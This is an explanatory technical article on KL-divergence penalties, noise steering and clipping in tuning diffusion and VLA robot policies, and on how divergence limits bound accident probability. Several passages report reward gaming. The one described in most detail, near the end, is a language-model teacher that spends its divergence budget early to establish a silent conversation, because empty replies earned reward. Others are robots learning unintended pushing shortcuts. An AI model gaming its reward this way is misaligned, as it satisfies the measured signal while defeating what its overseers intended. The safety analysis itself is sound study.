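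That error is conservative, since a small sum still guarantees a small divergence. However, training does not minimise the sum exactly. Changing an early round also alters the half-denoised chunks that later rounds receive, and Fan and colleagues leave this effect out of the gradient because calculating it takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues also leave it out.

The penalty is also an average over the situations the robot meets during training. Suppose a hand reaches across the table in 1% of them, and the tuned policy differs from the reference by 5 nats there and not at all elsewhere. The average divergence is then only 0.05 nats.

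### Half a nat towards a cup or towards a hand

Take one coordinate of the cup arm's gripper position at one moment, and suppose the reference policy's choice has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. Tuning shifts the mean by 2 centimetres. The divergence is

$$\frac{2^2}{2 \times 2^2} = 0.5 \text{ nats}$$

The formula squares the shift, so its direction makes no difference. Moving the arm 2 centimetres towards a cup gives the same half nat as moving it that far towards a hand.

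Shifts of the same size affect the 20-centimetre constraint very differently depending on their direction. If the gripper passes a hand at an average distance of 24 centimetres, it comes closer than 20 centimetres in about 2.3% of passes. Shifting the average 2 centimetres towards the hand raises that to 16%, while shifting it 2 centimetres away lowers it to 0.1%.

The penalty for a shift also depends on how much the reference policy varies. The same 2-centimetre shift has a penalty of 8 nats when the standard deviation is 5 millimetres, but only 0.02 nats when it is 10 centimetres. The penalty is therefore small wherever the demonstrators took many different routes, such as the open middle of the table, even if a person's hand is there today.

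In a diffusion policy, the engineer sets the standard deviation of each round through a noise schedule. The schedule that Ren and colleagues started from shrinks it to about 0.0001 in the last round. A difference of 0.01 between the two means would amount to 5,000 nats there, but only 0.005 nats at a standard deviation of 0.1. To avoid such extremes, they calculate probabilities as if the standard deviation were never below 0.1, even in rounds where the policy samples with less noise. The number of nats therefore depends on these settings as well as on the robot's movements.

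### Noise in training, none in operation

Many robots use a faster sampling procedure called DDIM, which has a setting $\eta$ between 0 and 1 that scales the fresh noise added in each round. Chen and colleagues tuned with $\eta = 1$, the full amount. Ren and colleagues also trained with $\eta = 1$ but evaluated their policies with $\eta = 0$, which makes denoising deterministic once the robot has drawn its starting noise.

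At $\eta = 0$ every $\sigma_k$ is zero, so the bound divides by zero and becomes infinite if the two means differ at all. The two policies may still behave very similarly, and their finished chunks still vary because the starting noise does. But the training penalty was computed for a noisy sampler that the deployed robot no longer uses.

The two samplers can behave differently in practice. *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (2025) reports that DDIM did not perform particularly well in simulated tasks. DDIM's larger deterministic steps are unreliable early on, when the half-denoised chunks are unlike those in training. The bound does not apply to flow-matching policies either, unless engineers substitute a random process, as in *Linear-DPO*.

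Engineers can check the deployed sampler directly by starting both policies from the same noise and observation and measuring how many centimetres apart the resulting movements are.

### Reverse KL and forward KL

The bound above applies to the reverse KL, which averages over the tuned policy's actions. Some methods instead use the forward KL, which averages over the reference policy's actions. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes that the two can favour different solutions when the model cannot match its target exactly. They also favour different solutions when a reward pulls the tuned policy away from the reference.

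Suppose the tuned cup arm takes a shortcut past the person's elbow 1% of the time, while the reference policy would take it once in a million. The two divergences are

$$\text{reverse: } 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.082$$

$$\text{forward: } 0.000001 \ln\frac{0.000001}{0.01} + 0.999999 \ln\frac{0.999999}{0.99} \approx 0.010$$

The forward KL multiplies the shortcut's term by one in a million, so that term almost vanishes. Nearly all of the forward KL therefore comes from moving 1% of the probability away from ordinary behaviour. If the shortcut's probability under the reference were one in a billion, the reverse KL would rise to 0.15 and the forward KL would stay at 0.010.

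Now suppose the reference policy pauses for the person 5% of the time, and tuning for speed cuts this to once in a million. The forward KL is then the larger of the two. The table also shows how strongly each divergence pushes the policy to undo the change, using the gradients in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*. The gradients are taken with respect to the scores the network gives each behaviour before converting them to probabilities.

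| Change after tuning | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Push from reverse KL | Push from forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut rises from one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Pause falls from 5% to one in a million | 0.051 | 0.49 | 0.00001 | 0.05 |

The reverse KL resists the new shortcut about nine times as strongly, but once the arm has stopped pausing, it does almost nothing to restore the pause. Both the shortcut and the pause matter to the person at the table. *TMPO* (2026) describes the extreme case for diffusion models, in which the tuned policy completely drops something the reference does. The forward KL then becomes infinite, whereas the reverse KL adds nothing for the dropped behaviour.

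### Does forward KL keep a policy in distribution?

In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) present a method called FKPD and claim that forward KL is better at preventing out-of-distribution actions. Both the shortcut example and the policy that maximises the penalised objective suggest the opposite.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out the objectives with reverse and forward KL side by side. With forward KL, setting the derivative to zero gives

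$$\pi^*(a \mid o) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid o)}{\lambda - r(o,a)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It must be higher than the reward of any action the reference might take. As $\lambda$ gets close to the highest reward, the denominator for that action approaches zero, and the action can become very likely even if the reference almost never takes it.

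In the earlier example, the arm's reference policy crosses the papers 80% of the time (reward 0.5) and takes the detour 20% of the time (reward 2.0), with $\beta = 0.5$. Suppose the arm can also take the shortcut past the elbow, which has a reward of 3.0 and a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. The best policy takes the shortcut 0.003% of the time with reverse KL and 74% of the time with forward KL. The policy that takes it 74% of the time is 1.4 nats from the reference policy in forward KL, but 9.7 nats in reverse KL.

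FKPD can still help, because Shan and colleagues calculate the penalty on recorded actions instead of the reference policy's own. The reference policy is frozen, so training can change only one part of the forward KL, the average of $-\ln \pi_\theta$ over the reference's actions. Using recorded actions in that average turns the penalty into the denoising loss from imitation training. FKPD therefore combines preference tuning with continued imitation, so engineers have to keep the original data.

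Shan and colleagues compare FKPD with the form of DPO that uses denoising errors. They argue that the reference network's errors in that loss act as a fixed offset, because they contain nothing trainable, and so do not directly control the policy. With such an offset, error can still rise on both preferred and rejected behaviour, as Fu and colleagues saw with images. FKPD's extra term directly penalises a rise in error on the recorded data.

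They tested this on six simulated tasks, three with a robot arm and three with walking or running robots. The figures show the percentage change in success rate or total reward from the start of preference tuning to the end, averaged over three training seeds:

| Task | FKPD | DPO with reference errors | DPO without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening | +40.0 | +21.7 | −42.1 |
| Drawer opening | +47.2 | +6.9 | −73.7 |
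| Button pressing | +58.6 | +60.9 | −100.0 |
| Walker2d | +75.4 | −88.7 | −95.1 |
| Hopper | +64.8 | −33.9 | −98.4 |
| HalfCheetah | +14.9 | −45.3 | −100.6 |

Continued imitation clearly prevented a collapse, especially on the locomotion tasks. But the experiment compared an imitation loss with DPO's implicit use of a reference. It did not test an explicit reverse KL penalty calculated on the tuned policy's own actions, like the one Chen and colleagues use, so it does not establish that forward KL is a better penalty than reverse KL.

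It also contains little evidence about human demonstrations or physical safety. For the arm tasks, a reinforcement-learning agent with a success rate of about 50% produced the recordings, and the labels came from another agent's estimates. The results cover success and reward but not collisions or forces. To assess out-of-distribution behaviour, the researchers tracked the denoising error on recorded segments. A rise in that error means that familiar behaviour has become less likely, but it does not show what the policy does instead. In a two-dimensional toy example, which does show this, the version with reference errors produced many points outside the original clusters and the forward-KL version produced few.

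In work on image generation, Fan and colleagues calculated one KL penalty on new images from the model during reinforcement learning, and others on a fixed set of images from the original model during supervised training. The penalty on new images preserved both reward and image quality. The penalties on fixed images reduced some faults, such as garish colours, but generally lowered the reward. The training methods also differed, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. But only a penalty calculated on the tuned model's own output can reflect new behaviour. Engineers can combine both kinds of penalty, as *DriveDPO* does with its KL term and its loss for similarity to human driving.

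### Freezing the policy and choosing its noise

With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise $w$ leads to exactly one action chunk for a given observation. Normally the robot draws $w$ at random. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) freeze the imitation policy and train a small second network to choose $w$, a method they call DSRL. If some noise sends the cup arm over the papers and other noise sends it around them, the second network can learn to pick noise that sends it around.

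Every movement is then an output of the original policy. That output is trustworthy only if the noise resembles the noise used in training, so Wagenmaker and colleagues keep each noise value between $-b$ and $b$. They found that $b$ generally works well between 1 and 3 when the robot learns by trial, and between 0.5 and 1.5 when it learns from recorded data.

This range restricts each value separately, so the noise as a whole can still be atypical. The VLA model π0 produces 50 actions of 32 numbers each, so it starts from 1,600 noise values. The root-mean-square size of that many random values is almost always within 0.05 of 1. Setting every value to 1.5 would satisfy a limit of $b = 1.5$, but random sampling would practically never produce such noise. To make learning easier, the researchers also chose only 32 values for π0 and repeated them for all 50 actions, a pattern that random sampling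 would not produce either.

Steering nevertheless improved task performance on real arms. A policy trained on ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl went from 2 to 9 successes in 10 trials after about 40 practice episodes. With π0, successes in 20 trials rose from 5 to 18 for turning on a toaster and from 15 to 19 for putting a spoon on a plate. The reward in these tests was task success, but engineers could use a reward learned from preferences instead.

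DSRL restricts which movements the robot can make, but not how often it makes each one. If one random draw in 1,000 sends the gripper close to a hand, the second network can choose that noise every time. The resulting policy is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats from the reference, although the frozen network still generates every movement. DSRL also cannot steer the robot around the papers if no noise produces that detour. Wagenmaker and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few options, and that they cannot predict how much a given policy will improve. Engineers can also draw several chunks from the frozen policy and execute only one that passes a safety check.

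### Adding a small correction

Residual reinforcement learning also leaves the policy frozen, but trains a second network to add a correction to each action. Engineers can cap this correction in physical units. With a cap of 1 centimetre, each commanded gripper position is within 1 centimetre of what the frozen policy would command in the same situation, whereas a limit in nats does not bound this distance.

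The cap limits each correction, but corrections can add up over the whole path. Each one leaves the arm in a slightly different place, so the frozen policy responds to a slightly different image. If the policy outputs movements relative to the current position, 25 chunks with a 1-centimetre correction each could carry the gripper up to 25 centimetres off course, unless the frozen policy steers it back.

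A small correction may also be too weak to fix a policy that often fails. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried one residual method on π0 in two simulated tasks and found no significant improvement. On one of those tasks, choosing π0's input noise instead raised success from about 20% to about 100%.

### Penalties, hard limits and limits per update

A divergence penalty puts a price on leaving the reference, and a large enough reward can pay it. Suppose the cup arm's reward rises by $g$ for every centimetre its path shifts towards the person, because that route is faster. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the objective for a shift of $x$ centimetres is $gx - \beta x^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is highest at

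$$x = \frac{g\sigma^2}{\beta}$$

A hard limit instead forbids any divergence from the reference above a set amount. A limit per update restricts only the distance from the previous version of the policy. The table compares them for $\sigma = 2$ centimetres and $\beta = 0.5$:

| Rule | Shift if $g = 0.25$ | Shift if $g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for distance from the reference | 2 cm | 8 cm |
| Hard limit of 0.5 nats from the reference | 2 cm | 2 cm |
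| Limit of 0.5 nats per update, after ten updates | 20 cm | 20 cm |

The hard limit holds the shift at 2 centimetres regardless of the reward. But if the limit applies to an average over training situations, the policy can still shift much further in a few of them. DSRL's limit on noise is stricter in this respect because the software can enforce it on every noise value before the robot moves.

PPO's clipping is the usual example of a limit on how much the policy changes in each update. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) applies it to robots that move among people. After imitation training, the objective contains the clipped reward term, a term for learning to predict rewards and a bonus for randomness, none of which ties the policy to the demonstrations. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* describes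 its clipping as regularisation relative to the "original policy", but the formula compares the new policy with the one that collected the latest data.

If clipping limits each update to a 20% increase in any action's probability, the shortcut that began at one in a million can still reach 1% after 51 updates. Drift can be faster when the limit applies to each denoising round separately, as it does in DPPO and the crowd-navigation work. If there are ten rounds and each becomes up to 20% more likely, the whole chain can become up to 6.2 times as likely in a single update. After five such updates, a chain that began at one in a million could be close to 1%. The actual change can be larger still, because clipping only removes the incentive to exceed the limit. Fan and colleagues used a much tighter limit of 0.01% for images, along with their penalty for distance from the original model.

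*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), a paper on language models, treats stable updates and closeness to the reference model as separate aims. Its experiments compared forward and reverse KL for keeping updates stable. Forward KL gave smoother training but lower final performance, which the paper attributes to overly restricted exploration.

A penalty also allows this kind of drift if the reference changes after each round, as in the methods of Xia et al. and Wu et al. Engineers who use such methods can keep a copy of the first imitation policy and measure the total drift from it.

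## What does staying close preserve in practice?

Experiments on robot arms and driving mostly confirm that staying close to the reference policy helps a robot keep its original skill. Few test whether the behaviour it keeps was safe.

### A new preference and an old skill

Chen and colleagues tested their KL penalty on two simulated tasks. The first is Push-T, the block-pushing task with the forbidden box. In the second, an arm with seven joints stacks a red block on a green one. For the stacking task, they tuned separately for two preferences, centring the blocks and lining up their edges.

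| Preference | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T: avoid the box | 98% | 90% | 58 | 120 |
| Stacking: centre the blocks | 88% | 92% | 122 | 131 |
| Stacking: line up the edges | 88% | 96% | 122 | 118 |

Push-T runs doubled in length because the tool had to go around the box. Runs had a limit of 200 steps, so some of the drop in success may come from runs that ran out of time. In stacking, the preferences helped the task. When the preference was to align the blocks, the final distance between their centres fell from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres, and a centred block is less likely to fall off.

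The weight on the penalty mattered most in Push-T. A large weight left the policy almost unchanged, while a small one let it satisfy the preference but lose much of its ability to push the block. The preference reward did not depend on the block, so only the penalty protected the original skill. In stacking, Chen and colleagues found no such simple relationship between the weight and success.

The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference. The sign is probably a misprint, since larger weights kept the policy closer in the experiments. The paper also describes its main Push-T measure as the share of runs that enter the forbidden box, and reports that tuning raised it from 0% to 100%. These figures presumably give the share of runs that stayed out, since Chen and colleagues attribute the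 longer runs to the detour around the box.

Their reward model also has a weakness that a divergence penalty can partly offset. It gives near-zero scores to places the original policy never visited, because nobody compared states there, and these scores are still higher than the low ones it gives inside the box.

Suppose the cup arm can take only two paths. One crosses the papers and has a reward of −1. The other passes over the person's lap, where the arm has never been, so the reward model gives it 0. The reference policy would choose the lap once in a million times. At $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the standard objective chooses it about seven times in a million. At $\beta = 0.05$, it chooses the lap 99.8% of the time. Staying close to the reference policy protects the person here only if the engineers set $\beta$ high enough, and the Push-T results suggest that they will be tempted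 to lower it when the policy isn't learning the preference.

### When the reference alone is too weak

A driving experiment suggests that the reference policy built into the DPO loss does not always keep the tuned policy close to it. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) tuned a model that predicts the path a car should take over the next five seconds. The model generated 12 paths for each scene. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model, was given camera images and top-down drawings of the paths and selected one as the best. Pairing that path with each of the others gave 11 preference pairs per scene.

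The evaluation used 479 scenes and two measures. The first is a score from 0 to 10, based on comparing the predicted path with three paths that people had rated. The second is the predicted path's average distance from the path that people rated highest.

| Training after the original model | Rater score | Distance from best-rated path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
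| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and DPO | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

DPO alone raised the rater score slightly, but the paths ended up 22% further from the ones people liked best. Each pair had one fixed label, and in that case the DPO loss alone does not stop drift. Adding imitation improved both measures.

The imitation term used the best-rated human path in each of 2,037 training scenes, so it gave the model new and better examples as well as an anchor. Imitation alone accounts for 0.55 of the 0.87 points gained in rater score. The experiment supports combining preferences with human examples, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from staying close to the original model. The size of the reduction in distance error is also uncertain, because the paper gives two figures for the original model's error. The headline improvement of 10% is based on 3.20 metres, but the 3.11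 metres used in this comparison would make it 7.6%.

Neither measure counts collisions or near misses. In one scene, a jaywalking pedestrian has almost finished crossing. The original and imitation-only models drive cautiously, while the fully tuned model takes a path that Xu and colleagues present as an improvement, calling it more efficient and human-like. Passengers might well prefer that path, but whether it is as safe depends on the gap to the pedestrian, which neither measure records directly.

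### What happens without a penalty

Some engineers deliberately leave out the KL penalty. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) tuned a VLA model with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. They removed the penalty because it requires a second copy of the model in memory, slows training and may discourage new behaviour. They also let each update raise an action's probability by up to 28% instead of 20%. Finally, they sampled actions more randomly during training, so that an action normally a million times less likely than the robot's first choice became only about 5,600 times less likely.

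Average task success rose from 91.0% to 99.1% on a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and from 38.3% to 68.8% on 12 simulated two-arm tasks. With training done entirely in simulation, average success on real arms rose from 17.5% to 38.5% over four tasks with 50 trials each.

The policy also learned to push objects, which nobody had demonstrated. In one simulated task the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration it grasps the can, carries it and puts it down, but after tuning it pushed the can across the table. The same thing happened in tasks that involved placing one object beside another. Pushing and carrying earned the same reward, and Li and colleagues present pushing as a more efficient solution.

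Pushing may be acceptable for a sealed can, but if the cup arm learned the same shortcut, it would slide full cups of hot tea past the person's hands, and a reward based only on cups delivered would be the same either way. A penalty for diverging from the reference policy could prevent this. Suppose pushing raises the success rate by 30 percentage points, and the reference policy would push once in a million runs. Switching entirely to pushing then produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, so the switch is worthwhile only if the penalty weight $\beta$ is below about 0.022.

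Removing the penalty may also make training less stable. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied the SimpleVLA-RL method to shirt folding and reports poor results, with gradients that sometimes grew out of control. The paper attributes this to the missing KL term. It also notes that SimpleVLA-RL does not officially support flow-matching models, so that mismatch may have contributed.

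Li and colleagues nevertheless found that a model could keep its old skills without a penalty for departing from demonstrated behaviour. They took a model trained with one demonstration per task, trained it further on nine of ten tasks by either imitation or reinforcement learning, and tested it on the tenth. They repeated this for nine different held-out tasks. Further imitation training often reduced success on the held-out task, in several cases to zero, while reinforcement learning increased success on all nine.

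### Why reinforcement learning often stays close anyway

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, which includes imitation, on language models and robot models. At similar performance on a new task, the models tuned by reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability. The KL divergence between the tuned and original models, measured on the new task, predicted this loss. Neither the size of the change in the network's weights nor the other candidates they tried, such as how many weights had changed, explained it.

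Reinforcement learning tends to produce a smaller divergence than imitation training on new demonstrations because it learns from the policy's own attempts. Suppose there are two ways for the cup arm to avoid the papers. The reference policy takes a detour 20% of the time and a high arc over the corner once in a million times. Early in reinforcement learning, the arm tries the detour in about a fifth of its runs and is rewarded for it, but it almost never tries the arc. If it switches entirely to the detour, its divergence from the reference policy is 1.6 nats. If the engineers instead trained it to imitate new demonstrations that happened to use the arc, the divergence would be 13.8 nats.

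This tendency is weaker than a penalty because it depends on which actions the policy tries. The extra randomness in SimpleVLA-RL made unusual actions more common in training, which may have helped the robot discover pushing. The tendency also doesn't give a policy skills it lacks. When Li and colleagues started from a model trained without demonstrations of five tasks, success stayed at zero on all of them after reinforcement learning. When they started from a model trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised average success from 28.2% to 50.4%.

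The result in *RL's Razor* gives engineers a useful warning sign, KL divergence, that a robot may be forgetting old tasks, meaning that its performance on them is dropping. If the original policy completed those tasks while pressing too hard on the table or knocking other objects aside, a policy that forgets nothing will keep doing so.

### Successful runs that break safety rules

Imitation policies do this often, at least in simulation. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, took two existing sets of robot tasks, left the tasks unchanged and checked every run against eight kinds of safety constraint:

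| What the constraint covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and furniture | 200 N |
| Force between a held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of a held object while the robot carries it | 15° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm |
| Torque at a joint | 87 N·m |
| The arm touching itself | not allowed |

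The 200-newton limit, roughly the weight of 20 kilograms, draws on ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, though the simulated scenes contain no people. The benchmark applies a constraint only where it makes sense for the task, so a robot that has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a rack does not break the tilt constraint. A run counts as unsafe if it breaks any constraint that applies.

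Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies on tabletop tasks, with 800 runs each. Fifteen succeeded in more than 90% of their runs, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In kitchen tasks, with nine policies and 900 runs each, between 38% and 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule. The most successful kitchen policy completed 81.9% of its runs and another completed 43.1%, but about half of each policy's runs were unsafe. Tilting would be a serious problem for an arm that carries tea, and the robot broke the tilt rule in 47% of the kitchen runs where it applied.

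Preserving skill has some safety value, because failed runs are unsafe more often. Across 18,000 runs, 58% of failures broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successes. If those rates stayed fixed, a policy whose success rose from 70% to 95% would see its unsafe runs fall from 33% to 24%. But at those rates, even a policy that never failed would be unsafe in 22% of runs. The calculation probably overstates the benefit, because much of the link between success and safety comes from some groups of tasks being harder both to complete and to do safely.

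Two of the 15 successful tabletop policies were tuned with reinforcement learning. Their runs were unsafe 23.6% and 21.8% of the time, within the range of the 13 policies trained only by imitation. With only two tuned policies, which also differ from the others in more than their tuning, the comparison cannot show whether tuning affected safety. It does show that a policy tuned with reinforcement learning can have a high success rate and still be unsafe about as often as policies trained only by imitation.

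These figures depend on where the limits are set. Raising the force limit to 500 newtons reduces the average share of unsafe tabletop runs from 22% to 13%, and lowering it to 100 newtons raises the share to 39%. Most tabletop force violations also lasted only one control step, or 50 milliseconds, and the simulator's estimates of such brief impacts are unreliable. When Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for at least two steps, the successful tabletop policies were still unsafe in 10% to 22% of runs. The rules may also not suit some tasks. Every successful run of every policy broke a rule when moving an object from a drawer to a counter, and perhaps no robot could do that task without firm contact.

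A small test on a real arm showed the same pattern. The policy learned from 200 demonstrations and succeeded in 26 of 40 runs. In four of those 26, the object slipped or fell from the gripper before the planned release but still landed in the box. One of the researchers judged the runs from video and checked only two of the eight constraints.

### Tuning with safety labels

If success and closeness leave these hazards in place, engineers can base the preference labels on safety. Fan and colleagues did this with π0.5, a flow-matching VLA model that completed nearly every task in one tabletop group. They ran it eight times from each of 200 starting arrangements. Of the 1,577 successful runs, 202 broke a rule, almost always by moving an object that wasn't part of the task. They then paired safe and unsafe successes from the same arrangement, which gave 607 pairs. Both runs in each pair completed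 the task, so the label reflected only safety.

The loss combines DPO with an imitation term. With $e^w$ for the network's error on the safe run and $e^l$ for its error on the unsafe one, it is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\Big[\big(e_\theta^{l} - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^{l}\big) - \big(e_\theta^{w} - e_{\mathrm{ref}}^{w}\big)\Big]\right) + \lambda\, e_\theta^{w}$$

Fan and colleagues set the reference weight $\beta$ to 200 and the imitation weight $\lambda$ to 20. Their $\beta$ multiplies differences between small squared errors, so 200 is not comparable with the 0.5 used for the cup arm.

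The two weights interact. At the start of training, the tuned network equals the reference, and the preference term pushes the error on the safe run down and the error on the unsafe run up, each with a strength of $\beta/2 = 100$. The imitation term adds 20 to the downward push on the safe run's error. Once the bracket has grown to 0.02, the preference term's strength has dropped to 3.6, so the imitation term dominates.

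In trial runs at $\beta = 500$ and $\beta = 1000$, the errors rose on both safe and unsafe runs, the same fault that Fu and colleagues saw in image models. A larger $\beta$ makes the preference term fade after a smaller change, which should hold the policy closer to the reference, but it also makes that term's initial push stronger. At $\beta = 1000$ the imitation term supplies only 4% of the initial push towards the safe run, against 17% at $\beta = 200$, which may be why it could not prevent the rise in errors.

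Fan and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each result on the same 200 runs, from arrangements the training had not used:

| Policy | Success | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 99.5% | 85.0% |
| DPO, first seed | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| DPO, second seed | 97.0% | 89.5% |
| DPO, third seed | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| DPO, average | 98.7% | 90.8% |

On average, tuning removed nearly two-fifths of the unsafe runs and lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. Imitation training on randomly chosen safe successes made only 86.0% of runs safe, so the comparison with unsafe runs seems to have helped. Results varied a lot between seeds, however, and the third seed had only seven fewer unsafe runs out of 200 than the original policy. The choice of test matters even more. In the main benchmark, which used different starting arrangements and a shorter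 time limit, the same untuned policy was safe in 75.5% of runs on these tasks, compared with 85.0% in this test. That difference is larger than the average gain from tuning.

The study doesn't isolate what closeness contributed, because every version of DPO it reports kept both the reference and the imitation term. The high success rate is consistent with both having protected the original skill. The policy became safer because of the information in the labels, which mostly covered one hazard, the movement of nearby objects. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the improvement carries over to other hazards or groups of tasks.

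The method was also limited to safe behaviour that the original policy already produced. It could not pair 32 of the 202 unsafe successes because none of the eight runs from the same arrangement was a safe success.

A KL penalty has the same dependence on the original policy. Suppose a share $s$ of the reference policy's runs are free of a hazard. The cheapest way to eliminate the hazard is to keep those runs in their original proportions and drop the rest, which costs

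$$-\ln s \text{ nats}$$

If the cup arm's reference policy knocks a neighbouring cup in 15% of runs, removing the habit creates a divergence of 0.16 nats from that policy. The divergence rises to 1.39 nats if the habit occurs in 75% of runs, and is infinite if it occurs in every run. At $\beta = 0.5$, a gain of just 0.08 in average reward would justify removing the 15% habit. But if the reward is for delivering cups quickly, leaving the neighbouring cup alone may not increase it at all. The penalty then favours keeping the habit, along with the skill of carrying cups.

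## Does a limit on divergence limit the chance of an accident?

A limit on reverse KL caps the tuned policy's accident probability, but the cap can be far above the reference policy's rate, even in the best case, where the reference policy has almost no dangerous habits to preserve. Suppose the cup arm's reference policy scalds someone in one run in a million, leaving aside for now whether imitation training could produce such a policy. If engineers then tune it and keep the reverse KL to a hundredth of a nat, that limit still allows an accident probability more than a thousand times higher.

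### How much one nat allows

Let $p_0$ be the probability of an accident in one run under the reference policy, and $p$ the probability after tuning. Let $D$ be the reverse KL between the two policies' trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with every observation and action. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use a chain rule for KL divergence that splits $D$ into parts. Applied to accidents, it gives

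$$D = \mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,p_0) + p\,D_{\text{accident}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{safe}}$$

$D_{\text{accident}}$ compares the two policies' accident runs with each other, and $D_{\text{safe}}$ does the same for the accident-free runs. Neither can be negative, so the first part cannot exceed the whole:

$$\mathrm{kl}(p\,\|\,p_0) = p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \;\le\; D$$

The table solves this for $p_0$ = one in a million. The last column assumes that the arm moves 1,000 cups a day.

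| Divergence over a whole run | Highest possible accident probability | Accidents at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | one in 1,000 days |
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 1.6 a day |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 12 a day |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 95 a day |

The ceiling on the accident rate rises so quickly because KL divergence takes the logarithm of the factor by which an event's probability changes, and weights it by how often the event happens. With a limit of 0.01 nats, accidents can become about 1,600 times as common. The logarithm of 1,600 is only 7.4, and it is weighted by the 0.16% of runs that then end in an accident.

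These are worst cases, and a policy 1 nat from the reference may differ only in which cup it moves first. The worst case can occur if the robot's choices alone determine whether there is an accident. The tuned policy then only has to make every accident run more likely by the same factor and every other run slightly less likely, which leaves $D_{\text{accident}}$ and $D_{\text{safe}}$ at zero. If an accident also requires a hand to appear at the wrong moment, tuning cannot make the hand appear more often, and the true maximum may be lower.

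One strength of the inequality is that it holds for every kind of accident, including kinds nobody has listed, as long as the reference policy rarely causes them. But to promise that tuning will at most double a one-in-a-million risk, engineers need a divergence limit of about 0.0000004 nats per run. With the 2-centimetre standard deviation used earlier, shifting a single gripper position by 0.02 millimetres would reach that limit.

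### Small divergences add up over a run

Engineers often apply the penalty to each decision separately. The divergence of the whole run is the sum over its decisions,

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\Big]$$

averaged over the runs that the tuned policy produces. The person, the cups and the laws of motion respond to a given action in the same way under either policy, so they add nothing to the sum.

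A divergence of 0.01 nats at each of 100 decisions adds up to 1 nat, which raises the ceiling on the chance of an accident from 0.16% to 9.5%. The cup arm executes 25 action chunks per run, so its divergence reaches 1 nat if each chunk contributes 0.04 nats.

The tuned policy can also use up all its permitted divergence on a few decisions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports this behaviour in a language model that played a teacher. The model was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The researchers set a fixed limit on the model's total divergence from the original model in each conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the tuned model used much of it early on to establish a pattern in which neither side said anything. The original model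 also predicted silence once that pattern was in place, so continuing it added almost no divergence.

Cohen and colleagues then made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, which lowered the average divergence per word. The share of empty replies from the teacher stayed about the same with a 10-nat budget and rose with a 20-nat one. They therefore advise engineers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per step.

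A robot could do something similar. If the cup arm makes one unusual choice and starts along the route near the person, the reference policy would probably continue along that route too. The remaining chunks then add almost no divergence, even though they are the dangerous ones. Under the accident inequality, a 10-nat budget would allow the probability of a one-in-a-million accident to rise to 76%. A 20-nat budget would set no limit, because even making the accident certain takes only 13.8 nats.

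### When the reference policy never has the accident

The case for a KL limit is strongest when the reference policy cannot cause the accident at all. Cohen and colleagues point out that an outcome with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under any policy whose reverse KL from the reference is finite. If a policy gave that outcome any probability $p$ above zero, the $\log(p/0)$ term would make the divergence infinite.

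Other measures lack this property. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes, so a limit of 0.01 allows the probability of an accident to rise from zero to 1%. A limit of 0.01 nats on forward KL allows the same rise, and a limit of 1 nat allows a rise from zero to 63%.

However, a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions gives every action some probability. Suppose the reference policy aims at a point with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, and an accident requires the gripper to land at least 20 centimetres to one side. A miss of ten standard deviations or more in that direction has a probability of about 8 in a trillion trillion, so testing the reference policy would never reveal it. Yet a divergence limit of 1 nat still allows the tuned policy to miss by that much 2% of the time.

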